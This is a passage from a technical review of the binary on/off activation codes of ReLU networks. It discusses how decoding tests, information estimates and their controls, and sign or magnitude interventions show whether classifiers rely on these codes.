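The codes are enough to come within two points of the network's accuracy in each case, and for VGG-19 they do slightly better. The table has no column for logistic regression on continuous activations, so it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the magnitudes would add.

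He and colleagues also report results for K-means, which groups the codes into ten clusters without using labels. Accuracy on MNIST ranges from 69.87% for a DenseNet to 99.95% for a VGG network. These figures are difficult to interpret because He and colleagues describe trying every pairing of a cluster with a label and keeping the highest accuracy, which, taken literally, would score only the best cluster.

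Göring and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour classification on last-layer codes was about as accurate as the networks in 540 large networks. A separate comparison of depths and widths showed a clear gap between the two accuracies in narrow or shallow networks.

### Untrained networks and the effect of training

Images of the same class often resemble each other, so their codes could be similar even without training. An untrained network with random weights can serve as a control. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the last-layer codes of the 10,000 MNIST test images with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other on a flat map. The trained network's codes formed ten clusters, one for each digit. In an untrained network, the last-layer codes had no visible structure, but the first-layer codes had some. The structure in the last layer therefore comes mainly from training, while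 part of the structure in the first layer comes from the images.

The codes change most at the start of training. Srivastava and colleagues recorded the code of every training image after each pass through the data and counted the bits that had flipped since the previous pass. On average, a unit flipped for about 20% of images at first, but that share fell below 5% after roughly three passes and kept falling. They conclude that training quickly assigns each image to a set of units and then mostly adjusts the weights of those units.

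However, the flip rate is an average over all units, including those that are always off and never flip. If more units became constant, the rate would fall even if the others were as unstable as before. A rate of 5% also means that 50 bits in a 1,000-bit code change per pass.

Srivastava and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 800 ReLU units from five random starting points, with and without dropout. When they stopped dropout training at about the same validation error as the networks without dropout, nearest-neighbour classification worked equally well on both sets of codes. Training longer with dropout lowered the validation error further and improved the codes.

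Width also has a large effect. He and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, varying its width from 3 to 100 units. Three units allow only eight codes for 60,000 training images, and simple classifiers on the codes were about 25% accurate. Wider layers raised accuracy above 90% for nearest neighbours and logistic regression. In networks with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off at around 50%, close to that of the networks themselves. More training data also helped, while random labels on 10% to 30% of the MNIST training images made the codes somewhat worse.

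### From one code per image to one code per class

A classifier can succeed on codes that are all different if codes of the same class are similar. It can also succeed because all the images of a class share a code. Davel and colleagues found both cases in the same network.

One experiment measured the share of each class's images that switched on each unit in a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units. Most units in the first two layers were on for some images from several classes. Deeper in the network, each unit was on for either nearly all of a class's images or none. A unit could be on for several classes, so the combination of units that were on identified the class.

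To measure this change, Davel and colleagues define a layer's perplexity for a class. If a fraction p of the images in the class has a given code, then

H = −Σ p·ln(p), and perplexity = e^H,

where the sum runs over all the codes that occur in the class. Perplexity is 1 if every image has the same code and equals the number of images if every code is different.

For example, if four images in a class of eight share code A, two share code B, one has code C and one has code D, the fractions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Then H = 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.260 + 0.260 = 1.213, and the perplexity is e^1.213, or about 3.4. It is below 4 because the images are spread unevenly over the four codes.

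The test sets have about 1,000 images per class. In networks with enough layers and units, the average perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and close to 1 in the last layers. It dropped sharply, especially in wide networks, but more gradually for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST. Narrow networks had lower perplexity in their early layers, even though 20 units allow about a million codes, far more than the number of images.

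Low perplexity alone does not show that codes identify the class. If every unit in a layer were off for every input, the perplexity would be 1 for every class, but all classes would share the same code. Davel and colleagues describe the late codes as fully class-specific. The evidence for this is the low perplexity together with the accuracy of their discrete classifier.

In *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) checked whether different classes share codes. In MNIST networks with 100 units per layer, they found no code shared by training images of different classes. In networks with 20 units per layer, they found many such codes, especially in the first layer. At the fifth layer of one of these smaller networks, four unusual-looking 5s had the same code as 3,221 images of the digit 3.

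They then trained a decision tree on each layer's codes. Each tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about whether particular units are on. The table gives averages over three networks, each with ten hidden layers of 100 units and trained on 55,000 MNIST images.

| Layer | Distinct codes | Questions in the tree | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60 |
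| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67 |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47 |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77 |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85 |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81 |

A tree needs at least nine yes-or-no questions to separate ten classes, so the tree for the last layer is as small as possible. Most of the gain in accuracy comes between the first and second layers, where almost every image still has its own code. The codes therefore become easier to classify before many of them merge.

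Many codes in the later layers are rare. When Mouton and Davel discarded the tenth-layer codes that occurred in fewer than 1,000 training images, only 15 remained, and the tree's test accuracy fell by about two percentage points to 95.75%.

The pattern of units that fire for all or none of a class may be less clear in other networks. Davel and colleagues found that batch normalisation and other sources of noise in training raised perplexity. In *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) converted the final features of an ordinary convolutional network to bits. Among CIFAR-10's deer images, the share that switched on each feature did not cluster near 0% and 100%. However, they set each feature's threshold to match the share of ones in another model, so this is not a direct test of ReLU gates.

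He and colleagues report that almost every training image has its own code in a well-trained network, which seems to be the opposite of what Davel and colleagues report. They measure this with the redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, where n is the number of images and m is the number of distinct codes. The ratio is near 0 when almost every code is unique and near 1 when many images share a few codes. For the eight images above, it is (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5. They also describe the ratio as the proportion of images that share a code with others, but for these eight images that proportion would be 6/8, or 0.75.

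The two findings are compatible because He and colleagues usually combine the codes of all layers into one, whereas Davel and colleagues treat each layer separately. In Mouton and Davel's networks, the redundancy ratio is about 0.005 for the first layer and 0.996 for the last. Adding layers to a code never merges groups of images, so the ratio for the whole network is at most about 0.005.

A low redundancy ratio is not evidence of learning. He et al. found a ratio of almost 0 on MNIST in an untrained network, whose codes were poor at identifying the class. Unique codes also make some measurements uninformative. Mouton and Davel's trees classified 100% of the training images correctly even at the first layer, but any tree can do this if images from different classes never share a code. According to *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, estimates of the information in a code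 also approach their maximum when nearly every input has its own code, whether or not the network has learned the classes.

Inputs unlike the training data can produce far fewer distinct codes. He and colleagues gave random inputs to networks trained on MNIST, with one hidden layer of 40 to 60 units, and found redundancy ratios above 0.8. For 10,000 inputs, this would mean fewer than 2,000 codes. They suggest that training makes regions smaller around the data but changes them little elsewhere. As evidence, they measured regions along random lines, and those containing MNIST images tended to be shorter than those containing random inputs.

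The choice of random inputs may account for much of this result. He and colleagues drew them from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, which they considered similar in scale to the images, whose pixels range from 0 to 1. But an MNIST image with 100 fully white pixels is at a distance of 10 from the origin. The random inputs are therefore all close to a black image and to one another, so many would share a code even if training had no effect specific to the data. Random inputs at the same distance from the origin as the images would make a better control.

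### Codes can identify a class without affecting the output

High decoding accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract information about the class from the codes, but not that the network uses the bits to reach its answer. For example, suppose the three-unit network from the first section has an output weight of 0 on h3, so that f = h1 + h2, and receives only inputs where x1 and x2 are both positive. Its task is to decide whether x1 + x2 is greater than 1, and it answers yes when f > 1.

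The network is always right, and so is a classifier that receives only the codes, because the code is 111 when the answer is yes and 110 when it is no. But the only bit that varies belongs to h3, which has no effect on the output. The units h1 and h2 are on for every input, so the network's answer depends entirely on their magnitudes. The codes would therefore get a perfect score on a decoding test even though the network doesn't use the difference between them.

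The same problem affects how we interpret errors. Srivastava and colleagues noticed that some misclassified images were in the wrong digit's cluster on their map of MNIST codes, such as 4s among the 9s. They took this as a sign that the network had selected the wrong set of units. But if earlier layers respond to a badly written 4 much as they do to a 9, both the bits and the magnitudes in the last layer will resemble those of a 9, and either could cause the error. To find out which does, a researcher has to change the bits or the magnitudes while the network is running and see whether its output changes.

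## Measuring the information in a code, and the controls this needs

The result of a decoding test depends on the classifier as well as the codes. Another approach is to calculate how many bits of information the codes contain about the class. This calculation needs only a table of counts, but the result is uninformative when nearly every input has its own code.

The standard measure of uncertainty about a label Y is its entropy. With p(y) as the probability of class y,

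H(Y) = −Σ p(y)·log2 p(y).

Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and ten have 3.32 bits. Let Π stand for the code. The mutual information between the label and the code is the average reduction in uncertainty that comes from knowing the code:

I(Y;Π) = H(Y) − H(Y|Π),

where H(Y|Π) is the uncertainty that remains. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* calls this the routing information. It is 0 when the code is unrelated to the label and H(Y) when the code always determines the label.

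### Why continuous activations are difficult to measure

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that a network in training first gains information about the labels and then discards information about the inputs. They linked the second phase to good performance on new data, but other researchers did not find that phase in ReLU networks. Much of the dispute was about how each side had estimated the information, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen describe in *Information Bottleneck* (2021).

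Measuring I(X;T), the information that a layer's activations T contain about the input X, is fundamentally difficult. An activation is a real number with unlimited digits, and a network without randomness can preserve the whole input in those digits. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that I(X;T) is infinite for continuous inputs and almost all weights if the units are tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLUs because they map many inputs to exactly zero. For a finite dataset of n inputs, I(X;T) stays at log2 n bits throughout training as long as no two inputs share an activation vector.

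The information about the label, I(Y;T), is always finite because it cannot exceed H(Y). Amjad and Geiger's account shows that it has a definite value for deterministic networks, although *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* describes it as ill-defined for them. This value is difficult to estimate from a sample in which every activation vector is different. The usual solution is to divide each unit's range into bins and treat vectors in the same bins as equal.

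Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, illustrates the effect of bin width with 512 points in four equally common classes. When the bins are so wide that all the points fall into one, the estimated information about the class is 0 bits. When the bins are narrow enough to separate the classes, the estimate is 2 bits, and it remains 2 bits even when every point has its own bin. Multiplying all the activations by a constant has the same effect as changing the bin width, so binned estimates can differ between two networks that compute the same function but scale their activations differently.

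Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that the earlier binned estimates tracked how tightly the activations cluster. Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks whose activations could take only a few values, so they could calculate the information exactly. They found no loss of information about the input in hidden ReLU layers.

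On/off codes also take a finite number of values, and they need no bin width.

### Dividing the information between the code and the activations

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* relates the information in the code to the information in a layer's activations. Here Π contains the bits of all layers up to and including the one that outputs T. The information in both together, I(Y;Π,T), does not depend on which we learn first, so

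I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T|Π) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;Π|T).

Rearranging gives

I(Y;T) = I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T|Π) − I(Y;Π|T).

The within-region information, I(Y;T|Π), is the information about Y that the activations T add when the code Π is already known. The routing loss, I(Y;Π|T), is the information about Y that the code would add if the activations were already known.

A network that computes |x| shows how these terms can vary. Its first layer has the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its second layer has one unit that adds them, so T = |x|. The second-layer unit is always on (except at x = 0), so the code is 101 for positive x and 011 for negative x. Suppose x is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, and consider two possible labels, each with an entropy of 1 bit:

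| Label | Routing information | Within-region information | Routing loss | I(Y;T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether x is more than 0.5 from zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the label is the sign of x, the code determines it, so the activations add no information. But the second layer outputs |x|, which is the same for x and −x, so its output contains no information about the sign and the whole bit is lost. If the label is whether |x| exceeds 0.5, each code covers the same share of each class and so contains no information about the label, while the second layer's output determines the label.

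Codes can therefore contain either more or less information about a label than the continuous layer. They can contain more only because they include bits from earlier layers. A unit is on exactly when its output is positive, so if T were the first layer's pair of outputs, it would determine the code and the routing loss would be 0. For the same reason, a code from a single layer never contains more information than that layer's activations.

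The paper proves that routing loss occurs exactly when, with nonzero probability, different regions produce the same activation values and the mix of classes at those values differs between the regions. Montúfar and colleagues used this kind of overlap, called folding, to build networks with many regions. Folding loses label information only if it gives inputs from different classes the same activation values.

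### Estimating routing information from counts

Of the terms in the decomposition, only the routing information can be estimated directly from counts. The plug-in estimator replaces each probability in the definition with a frequency:

Î = Σ (n_yc/N)·log2[n_yc·N / (n_y·n_c)],

where N is the number of inputs, n_yc is the number in class y with code c, n_y and n_c are the totals for the class and the code, and the sum runs over the non-empty cells. For example, suppose four cats and four dogs produce two codes:

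| | Code A | Code B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Dogs | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The two cells with 3 inputs each contribute (3/8)·log2(24/16) = 0.219 bits, and the two with 1 input each contribute (1/8)·log2(8/16) = −0.125 bits. The four contributions sum to an estimate of 0.19 bits out of a possible 1.

Now suppose each of the same eight animals has its own code. The table has eight columns with one animal in each, and every animal contributes (1/8)·log2(8/4) = 0.125 bits, so the estimate is 1 bit, the full entropy of the label. It would still be 1 bit if we reassigned the labels at random, keeping four of each, because a code that occurs once always appears to determine its label.

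To detect this, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports the occupancy ρ, the number of distinct codes divided by the number of inputs. It is 2/8 = 0.25 for the first table and 1 for the second. He and colleagues' redundancy ratio equals 1 − ρ. They found that almost every training image has its own code, which means ρ is close to 1. When ρ is that high, the partition is saturated and the estimate is not evidence about learning.

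Average occupancy can hide a long tail of rare codes, so the share of inputs whose code no other input has is also useful. This share estimates the probability u that a new input will have a code not in the table. The paper shows that the error from such unseen codes is at most u·H(Y) plus the entropy of an event with probability u. Even a small u can matter, since for ten equally likely classes and u = 5%, the bound is 0.17 + 0.29 = 0.45 bits.

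### How the estimate compares with others

The researchers compared the plug-in estimate with three other estimators on 75 small networks, using five random starts for each architecture. They calculated every estimate at the last hidden layer, on inputs they had not used for training.

| Data | Classes | Inputs for the estimate | H(Y) in bits | Hidden layers | Units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
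| Synthetic points in the plane | 7 | 2,000 | 2.639 | 3 or 5 | 5, 9 or 25 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 2 | 114 | 0.949 | 3 or 5 | 5, 9 or 25 |
| MNIST, reduced to 10 numbers per image | 10 | 10,000 | 3.319 | 3 | 3, 5 or 7 |

The plug-in estimate correlated at 0.911 with estimates from binning (eight bins per unit), 0.922 with those from k-means clustering (as many clusters as classes) and 0.892 with those from KSG, which uses distances between neighbouring activation vectors.

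These figures overstate the agreement because they pool three datasets with very different label entropies. Any estimator that gives low values for the cancer data and high values for MNIST would correlate well with the others. Across the 15 MNIST networks alone, the correlations are 0.690, 0.720 and 0.759. The correlations also depend on the settings. With 30 bins per unit, the correlation between binning and the plug-in estimate on MNIST is −0.888 with a common correction for small samples and 0.824 without it.

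KSG uses the continuous activations and the plug-in estimate uses only the codes, so a gap between them can be informative. For the MNIST networks with 5 or 7 units per layer, KSG gave about 2.7 to 2.8 bits at every layer, while the plug-in estimate gave about 0.95 bits at the first layer and 2.0 at the third. Routing loss is zero at the first layer, so the gap of about 1.8 bits there must be within-region information, to the extent that KSG is accurate (it is known to overestimate for layers with few units). With that caveat, the first layer's magnitudes in these narrow networks contain much more information about the digit than its bits do.

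The rise from 0.95 to 2.0 bits is weaker evidence about what the deeper layers learned, because each layer's code includes the bits from earlier layers, and adding bits can never reduce the estimate. The estimate would also rise or stay level with depth in an untrained network.

KSG failed on five of the cancer networks. In each, an earlier layer was entirely off for many inputs, so 23% to 78% of the inputs had exactly the same activation vector at the last layer. KSG assumes that such ties do not occur, and its raw estimate was negative for four of the five networks. The plug-in estimate does not depend on distances, so it was unaffected.

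### Why statistical corrections do not fix saturation

The plug-in estimate tends to be too high for small samples, and statisticians have developed several corrections. The Miller–Madow correction subtracts

(number of codes − 1)(number of classes − 1) / (2N·ln 2).

This correction works when most codes are shared by many inputs. At occupancies below 0.05, the average correction was 0.114 bits, which is less than the variation between random starts. But if each of 10,000 inputs from ten classes has its own code, the formula subtracts about 6.49 bits from an estimate of 3.32 bits. This gives −3.17 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. The lowest value in the experiments was −3.169 bits.

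Three other corrections (Grassberger, Chao–Shen and Chao–Wang–Jost) fail less visibly. At occupancies above 0.9, they left the estimates within 0.07 bits of the label entropy H(Y) on average. All three correct the entropy of the codes and the joint entropy of codes and labels. When every input has its own code, these two entropies need almost the same correction, so the corrections nearly cancel when one entropy is subtracted from the other.

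Error bars don't reveal saturation either, because an estimate that has reached its ceiling varies little between random starts. The standard deviation between starts was 0.148 bits at occupancies below 0.05 and 0.002 bits above 0.9.

### Merging codes with similar linear maps

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* proposes a different solution, which it calls the functional quotient. It merges codes that give nearly the same linear map from the input to the recorded layer. Let A and A′ be the matrices of two regions, leaving out the constants. Two codes can merge if they have the same active units in the recorded layer and

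‖A − A′‖ / [½(‖A‖ + ‖A′‖)] ≤ ε,

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The tolerance ε ranges from 0 to 2, and the researchers recommend 0.2 to 0.5. Merging codes can only discard information, so the information in the merged codes is a lower bound on the routing information.

The tests used MNIST images reduced to between 2 and 20 numbers, and networks with three hidden layers. The table gives occupancy for images reduced to 10 numbers. Its last column covers images reduced to 10, 15 or 20 numbers, with ε = 0.5.

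| Units per layer | Occupancy | Distance of the merged estimate below H(Y), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.743 | 0.266 to 0.425 |
| 25 | 0.954 | 0.027 to 0.074 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.004 or less |

Merging has a clear effect with 15 units per layer, but almost none with 50, where nearly every region has a distinct linear map. Most networks in use are far wider than 50 units, so the method does not solve saturation for them. A drop below H(Y) also does not prove that the new estimate is accurate, since merging codes at random would lower the estimate too.

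The tolerance ε is a free choice that affects the result. Increasing it from 0.3 to 0.5 changed some estimates by up to 0.304 bits. At ε = 0.3, changing the order in which the algorithm visits the codes changed the estimates by up to 0.148 bits. Merging also makes the result sensitive to the scale of each unit, which on/off codes avoid. Rescaling one unit in the recorded layer multiplies one row of every matrix A, which can change which codes merge.

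A decoding test can provide a lower bound without any merging, because a classifier's guess of the label from the code cannot contain more information about the label than the code does. With ten classes there are only ten possible guesses, so an ordinary test set is large enough to estimate the information in the guess. In Mouton and Davel's MNIST networks, first-layer codes had an occupancy of 0.995, yet a decision tree fitted to them classified 89.60% of test images correctly. By Fano's inequality, a guess with that accuracy contains at least about 2.5 of the label's 3.32 bits. The plug-in estimate for the same codes would be close to 3.32 bits regardless of the tree's accuracy.

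### Networks trained on permuted labels

Even at moderate occupancy, a high estimate may have little to do with learning. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* tests this by training new networks on randomly permuted labels and measuring how much information their codes contain about the true labels. The table gives the results for the points in the plane, where H(Y) is 2.639 bits. The networks have three hidden layers, and the merged estimates use ε = 0.3.

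| Units per layer | Training labels | Test accuracy (%) | Occupancy | Routing information (bits) | After merging (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | 97.9 | 0.030 | 1.949 | 1.829 |
| 5 | Permuted | 19.6 | 0.022 | 1.411 | 1.096 |
| 25 | True | 99.5 | 0.304 | 2.535 | 2.362 |
| 25 | Permuted | 15.9 | 0.245 | 2.433 | 2.329 |

When trained on permuted labels, the wide network classifies only 15.9% of the test points correctly, but its codes still contain 2.433 bits, or 92% of the maximum. Training on the true labels instead adds 0.102 bits for the wide network and 0.538 bits for the narrow one.

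The estimate is high mainly because the wide network's boundaries cut the plane into hundreds of small patches, and points in the same patch usually belong to the same class. Almost any fine division of the plane would give a high estimate. Saturation is not the main reason, since the network has about one code for every four points. Sampling error also seems to play a small part. For the wide network trained on true labels, using all 10,000 points instead of 2,000 lowered the estimate only from 2.535 to 2.515 bits.

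Merging helps with the narrow network, widening the gap between true and permuted labels from 0.538 to 0.733 bits, but it shrinks the wide network's gap to 0.033 bits.

### Untrained networks and the angle between inputs

A simpler control is an untrained network. For He and colleagues' untrained MNIST network, whose codes were nearly all unique, a plug-in estimate would be close to the full 3.32 bits, even though simple classifiers did poorly on the codes. This is because mutual information doesn't depend on how hard it is to work out the class from the code. Random serial numbers, one per image, would also contain full information about the classes, but working out the class would require a table matching numbers to classes. As Amjad and Geiger point out, any one-to-one relabelling of the codes leaves mutual information unchanged, so high mutual information does not imply a simple decision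 rule.

Some methods for designing networks use codes before training. *DAS* (2022) describes a score that ranks untrained architectures by the Hamming distances between the codes of different inputs, on the theory that a network that already separates its inputs well is more likely to become accurate.

Codes of untrained networks are not arbitrary, however. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, state how similar they should be for a layer of units with random Gaussian weights. For units without biases, the expected fraction of bits in which two inputs differ is

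θ/π,

where θ is the angle between the inputs in radians.

To prove this, it is enough to consider the plane that contains the two inputs and the origin. A unit without a bias switches on or off along a flat boundary through the origin, which cuts this plane in a line. Since the unit's weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction, the line is equally likely to lie at any angle within a half-turn of π. It separates the two inputs if it falls in the angle θ between them, which happens with probability θ/π. Inputs at an angle of 30° therefore differ in a sixth of their bits on average, and inputs at right angles differ in half.

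If units have random biases, the same formula applies after adding to each input one more coordinate, which is the same for all inputs and represents the scale of the biases. For example, suppose two inputs of equal length are at right angles, and the extra coordinate equals their length after scaling. The cosine of the new angle is 1/2, so the angle is 60° and the codes differ in a third of their bits instead of half.

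In a wide untrained first layer, the Hamming distance between two codes is therefore a noisy measure of the angle between the inputs. Two images of the digit 1 have many bright pixels in the same places, so the angle between them is small and their codes are similar even before training. This could explain the structure that Srivastava and colleagues saw in the first-layer codes of an untrained network.

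Codes become more alike in the later layers of a random network. In wide layers without biases, two inputs that start 90° apart are about 71° apart after one layer and 60° after two, so the expected fraction of bits that differ between their codes falls from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.40 in the second and 0.34 in the third. This fraction also varies less from pair to pair in later layers, which fits the lack of visible structure in the last layer of Srivastava and colleagues' untrained network.

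The noise falls as the network gets wider. For inputs at 30°, the standard deviation of the Hamming distance is about 0.053 with 50 units and 0.012 with 1,000. The expected distance differs by only 0.056 between 30° and 40°, so 50 random units can barely distinguish the two angles. The untrained MNIST networks of He and colleagues had 40 to 60 units, which may partly explain why their codes were poor. A wider untrained network could do much better, so the control needs the same width as the trained network.

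### Controls for claims about codes

To show that training put class information into the codes, a researcher has to show that the trained network exceeds suitable controls on the same inputs. A claim of this kind should come with:

- The label entropy, the occupancy and the share of inputs that are alone in their code, for exactly the layers in the code.
- An estimate with shuffled labels in the count table. The codes stay the same, so any information that remains is due to the finite sample. This takes seconds and requires no training.
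- The same measurement on several untrained networks with the same architecture, initialisation scheme and preprocessing. This shows how much comes from the inputs and the random weights.
- The same measurement on networks trained on permuted labels and evaluated on the true ones, along with their accuracy on both sets of labels. A network that memorised the permuted labels is a different control from one that failed to fit them.
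- A comparison with the inputs themselves. If codes of the same class are closer together, this should still hold among pairs of inputs at similar angles.
- A decoding test on new inputs, especially at high occupancy, where the plug-in estimate is uninformative.
- Results for several tolerances and visiting orders if the analysis merges codes, and for several bin widths if it compares codes with binned activations.

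## Testing whether the network relies on the code or on the magnitudes

An intervention can show whether a network uses its codes, which decoding tests and information estimates cannot do. A researcher changes the bits or the magnitudes while the network is running and measures how its accuracy changes. If the network still answers correctly without a layer's magnitudes, the rest of the network can work from that layer's bits.

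Separating the two is difficult because the magnitudes in one layer help determine the bits in the next. Suppose the three-unit network from the first section answers yes when its extra second-layer unit, h4 = ReLU(f − 0.5), is on. The inputs (0.8, 0.6) and (1.2, 0.9) share the first-layer code 111, but f is 0.6 for the first and −0.1 for the second, so h4 is on only for the first. A researcher who scrambles the first-layer magnitudes can either let h4 respond, which may change its bit, or hold h4 at its original bit, which preserves information that came from the magnitudes. Much of the disagreement about how to interpret these experiments comes from this choice.

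### Replacing one layer with its bits

The simplest intervention changes one layer and recomputes the later layers. *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments of this kind that the team ran in 2020. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the activations of one layer at a time with that layer's bits, and measured accuracy without retraining. They multiplied the bits by a constant to keep the layer's overall scale.

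If the constant is the average of the active units, the three-unit network's activations for (0.8, 0.6) change from (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), and f changes from 0.6 to 0. In fact, f becomes 0 for every input with code 111, because it equals c + c − 2c for any constant c. For (0.3, 0.4), the activations change from (0.3, 0.4, 0) to (0.35, 0.35, 0), and f stays at 0.7. The formula that Jung and colleagues give seems to calculate the constant separately for each image, as in this example, so the new activations still contain one number about the original magnitudes.

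They tested small networks with five convolutional layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and VGG16, a much deeper network, on ImageNet. They report most of the accuracies only as curves. On MNIST, they conclude that the bits of the first and last convolutional layers hold more than 90% of the information needed for classification. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the last convolutional layer's bits was close to that of the original network. In both small networks, accuracy was lower with the bits of the middle layers, where a larger share of units was on. In VGG16, accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer, but the last layer's bits again preserved much of the original accuracy.

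This is a fairly natural test because off units stay off, on units stay positive and the later layers run as usual. The results therefore support the view that the end of a network can work largely from the bits of its last convolutional layer. (Jung and colleagues also used these bits to make heat maps, which belong with the explanations of individual predictions.)

The dip in the middle layers is harder to interpret. The bits there may carry too little information, or the later weights, which Jung and colleagues did not retrain, may be unable to use the information in this form. Using one constant for a whole layer also means that rescaling a unit can change the accuracy after the replacement. Using each unit's own average instead would avoid this.

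### Changing every layer at once

Göring and colleagues altered every hidden layer of a network at once. They write each activation as h = S·M, where M is its absolute value and S is its sign. For a ReLU unit, S is +1 when the unit is on and −1 when it is off. The smooth functions they tested are tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, and SiLU and GELU, two relatives of ReLU that output small negative numbers for most negative inputs.

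The first experiment was the decoding test mentioned earlier, in which classifying inputs by their 15 nearest neighbours in last-layer codes was about as accurate as using the 540 networks themselves. The networks covered three architectures (fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and vision transformers), four activation functions, three datasets, five training-set sizes and three random seeds.

The comparison of depths and widths used another 353 SiLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. The gap in narrow or shallow networks fell below three percentage points once a network was both wide and deep enough. A few networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, show that width alone is not enough. At 1,024 units per layer, a network with eight hidden layers was 82.6% accurate, and classification by ten nearest neighbours was 78.0% accurate. With ten hidden layers, the accuracies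 were 83.0% and 82.6%.

Göring and colleagues then ran two interventions. In each, they selected every hidden unit independently with probability α.

| | Flipping signs | Randomising magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a selected unit | Its output is multiplied by −1 | Its magnitude becomes the absolute value of a random number from a standard normal distribution |
| Signs in later layers | The network recomputes them | The researchers restore them from an earlier, undisturbed run |
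| Magnitudes in later layers | The network recomputes them | The network recomputes them, except in selected units |

They applied both to fully connected networks trained on SVHN and to ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with each of the four activation functions. Flipping 20% of the signs lowered accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, in all eight cases. Randomising 100% of the magnitudes had very different effects:

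| Network | Effect of randomising every magnitude |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all four activation functions | Accuracy stays at 93–95% |
| Fully connected, tanh | Loses about 2 points |
| Fully connected, SiLU | Loses about 32 points |
| Fully connected, GELU | Loses about 34 points |
| Fully connected, ReLU | Loses about 36 points |

Göring and colleagues conclude that classification depends far more on the signs than on the magnitudes. For plain ReLU networks, though, the intervention supports this conclusion less strongly than the decoding test does. Nearest-neighbour classification on the codes was about as accurate as the network, but the network's accuracy fell by 36 points when the signs were kept and the magnitudes were randomised. Part of that loss may come from how the experiment treats units that are off.

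### What happens to units that are off

A ReLU unit that is off has a sign of −1 and a magnitude of 0, according to the paper's appendices. Flipping its sign doesn't change its output, since −1 × 0 and +1 × 0 are both 0. Flipping the sign of a unit that is on changes its output from m to −m, which a ReLU never produces.

Flipping the sign of a ReLU unit's output is therefore different from flipping its gate. In the three-unit network, the input (0.8, 0.6) gives h3 = 0.4 and f = 0.6. Switching h3 off would raise f to 1.4, but negating it raises f to 2.2, a change twice as large. For (0.3, 0.4), h3 has a pre-activation of −0.3 and is off. Opening its gate would let −0.3 through and change f from 0.7 to 1.3, but flipping the sign of its output, which is 0, leaves f at 0.7. The collapse at 20% shows that ReLU networks cannot tolerate many negated activations, but it doesn't show what would happen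 if 20% of the gates changed state.

Taken literally, the formula for randomising magnitudes, S·M, changes an off unit's output from 0 to a negative random number. The appendices do not specify whether the experiment did this or kept off units at 0.

Göring and colleagues' explanation for the losses suggests that they followed the formula literally. They point out that tanh is symmetric, so its sign and magnitude are independent, unlike those of the other functions. They measure the asymmetric part by [φ(z) + φ(−z)]/2, where φ is the activation function. At z = 1 this is 0.50 for ReLU, 0.34 for GELU, 0.23 for SiLU and 0 for tanh, which matches the order of the losses. For a ReLU, this part is missing only if off units output negative numbers.

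We can work out what that would do to the output. A standard normal random number has an average absolute value of about 0.8. If w_cj is the weight from unit j to class c and b_c is the bias, the average score of class c becomes

0.8·(Σ w_cj over on units) − 0.8·(Σ w_cj over off units) + b_c,

which equals

1.6·(Σ w_cj over on units) − 0.8·(Σ w_cj over all units) + b_c.

The middle term is the same for every image, so it always favours the same classes, and adjusting the output layer's biases could remove it. If the experiment did send negative numbers through off units, some of the 36-point loss is an artefact, and plain ReLU networks may rely on magnitudes less than the result suggests.

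### The two interventions do different amounts of damage

The comparison between flipped signs and random magnitudes is also uneven, partly because they add different amounts of noise. If a unit's output is m and its sign flips with a probability of 20%, the result has an average of 0.6m and a standard deviation of 0.8m, or 1.33 times the average. A random magnitude has an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, or 0.76 times the average. Relative to the average, flipping a fifth of the signs adds more noise to each active unit than replacing its magnitude altogether.

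The other reason is that the damage from flipped signs accumulates. Each layer computes new signs and magnitudes from disturbed inputs, and then has 20% of its signs flipped. Even if the gates stayed the same, a contribution passing through eight layers would shrink on average to 0.6⁸, or about 2%, of its original value. When the magnitudes are random, restoring the signs prevents most of this accumulation.

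Göring and colleagues say the asymmetry is deliberate. If random magnitudes could affect later layers freely, they would change signs there, and the experiment would no longer isolate the magnitudes. They argue that flipping a sign needs no such correction because −m and m have the same magnitude.

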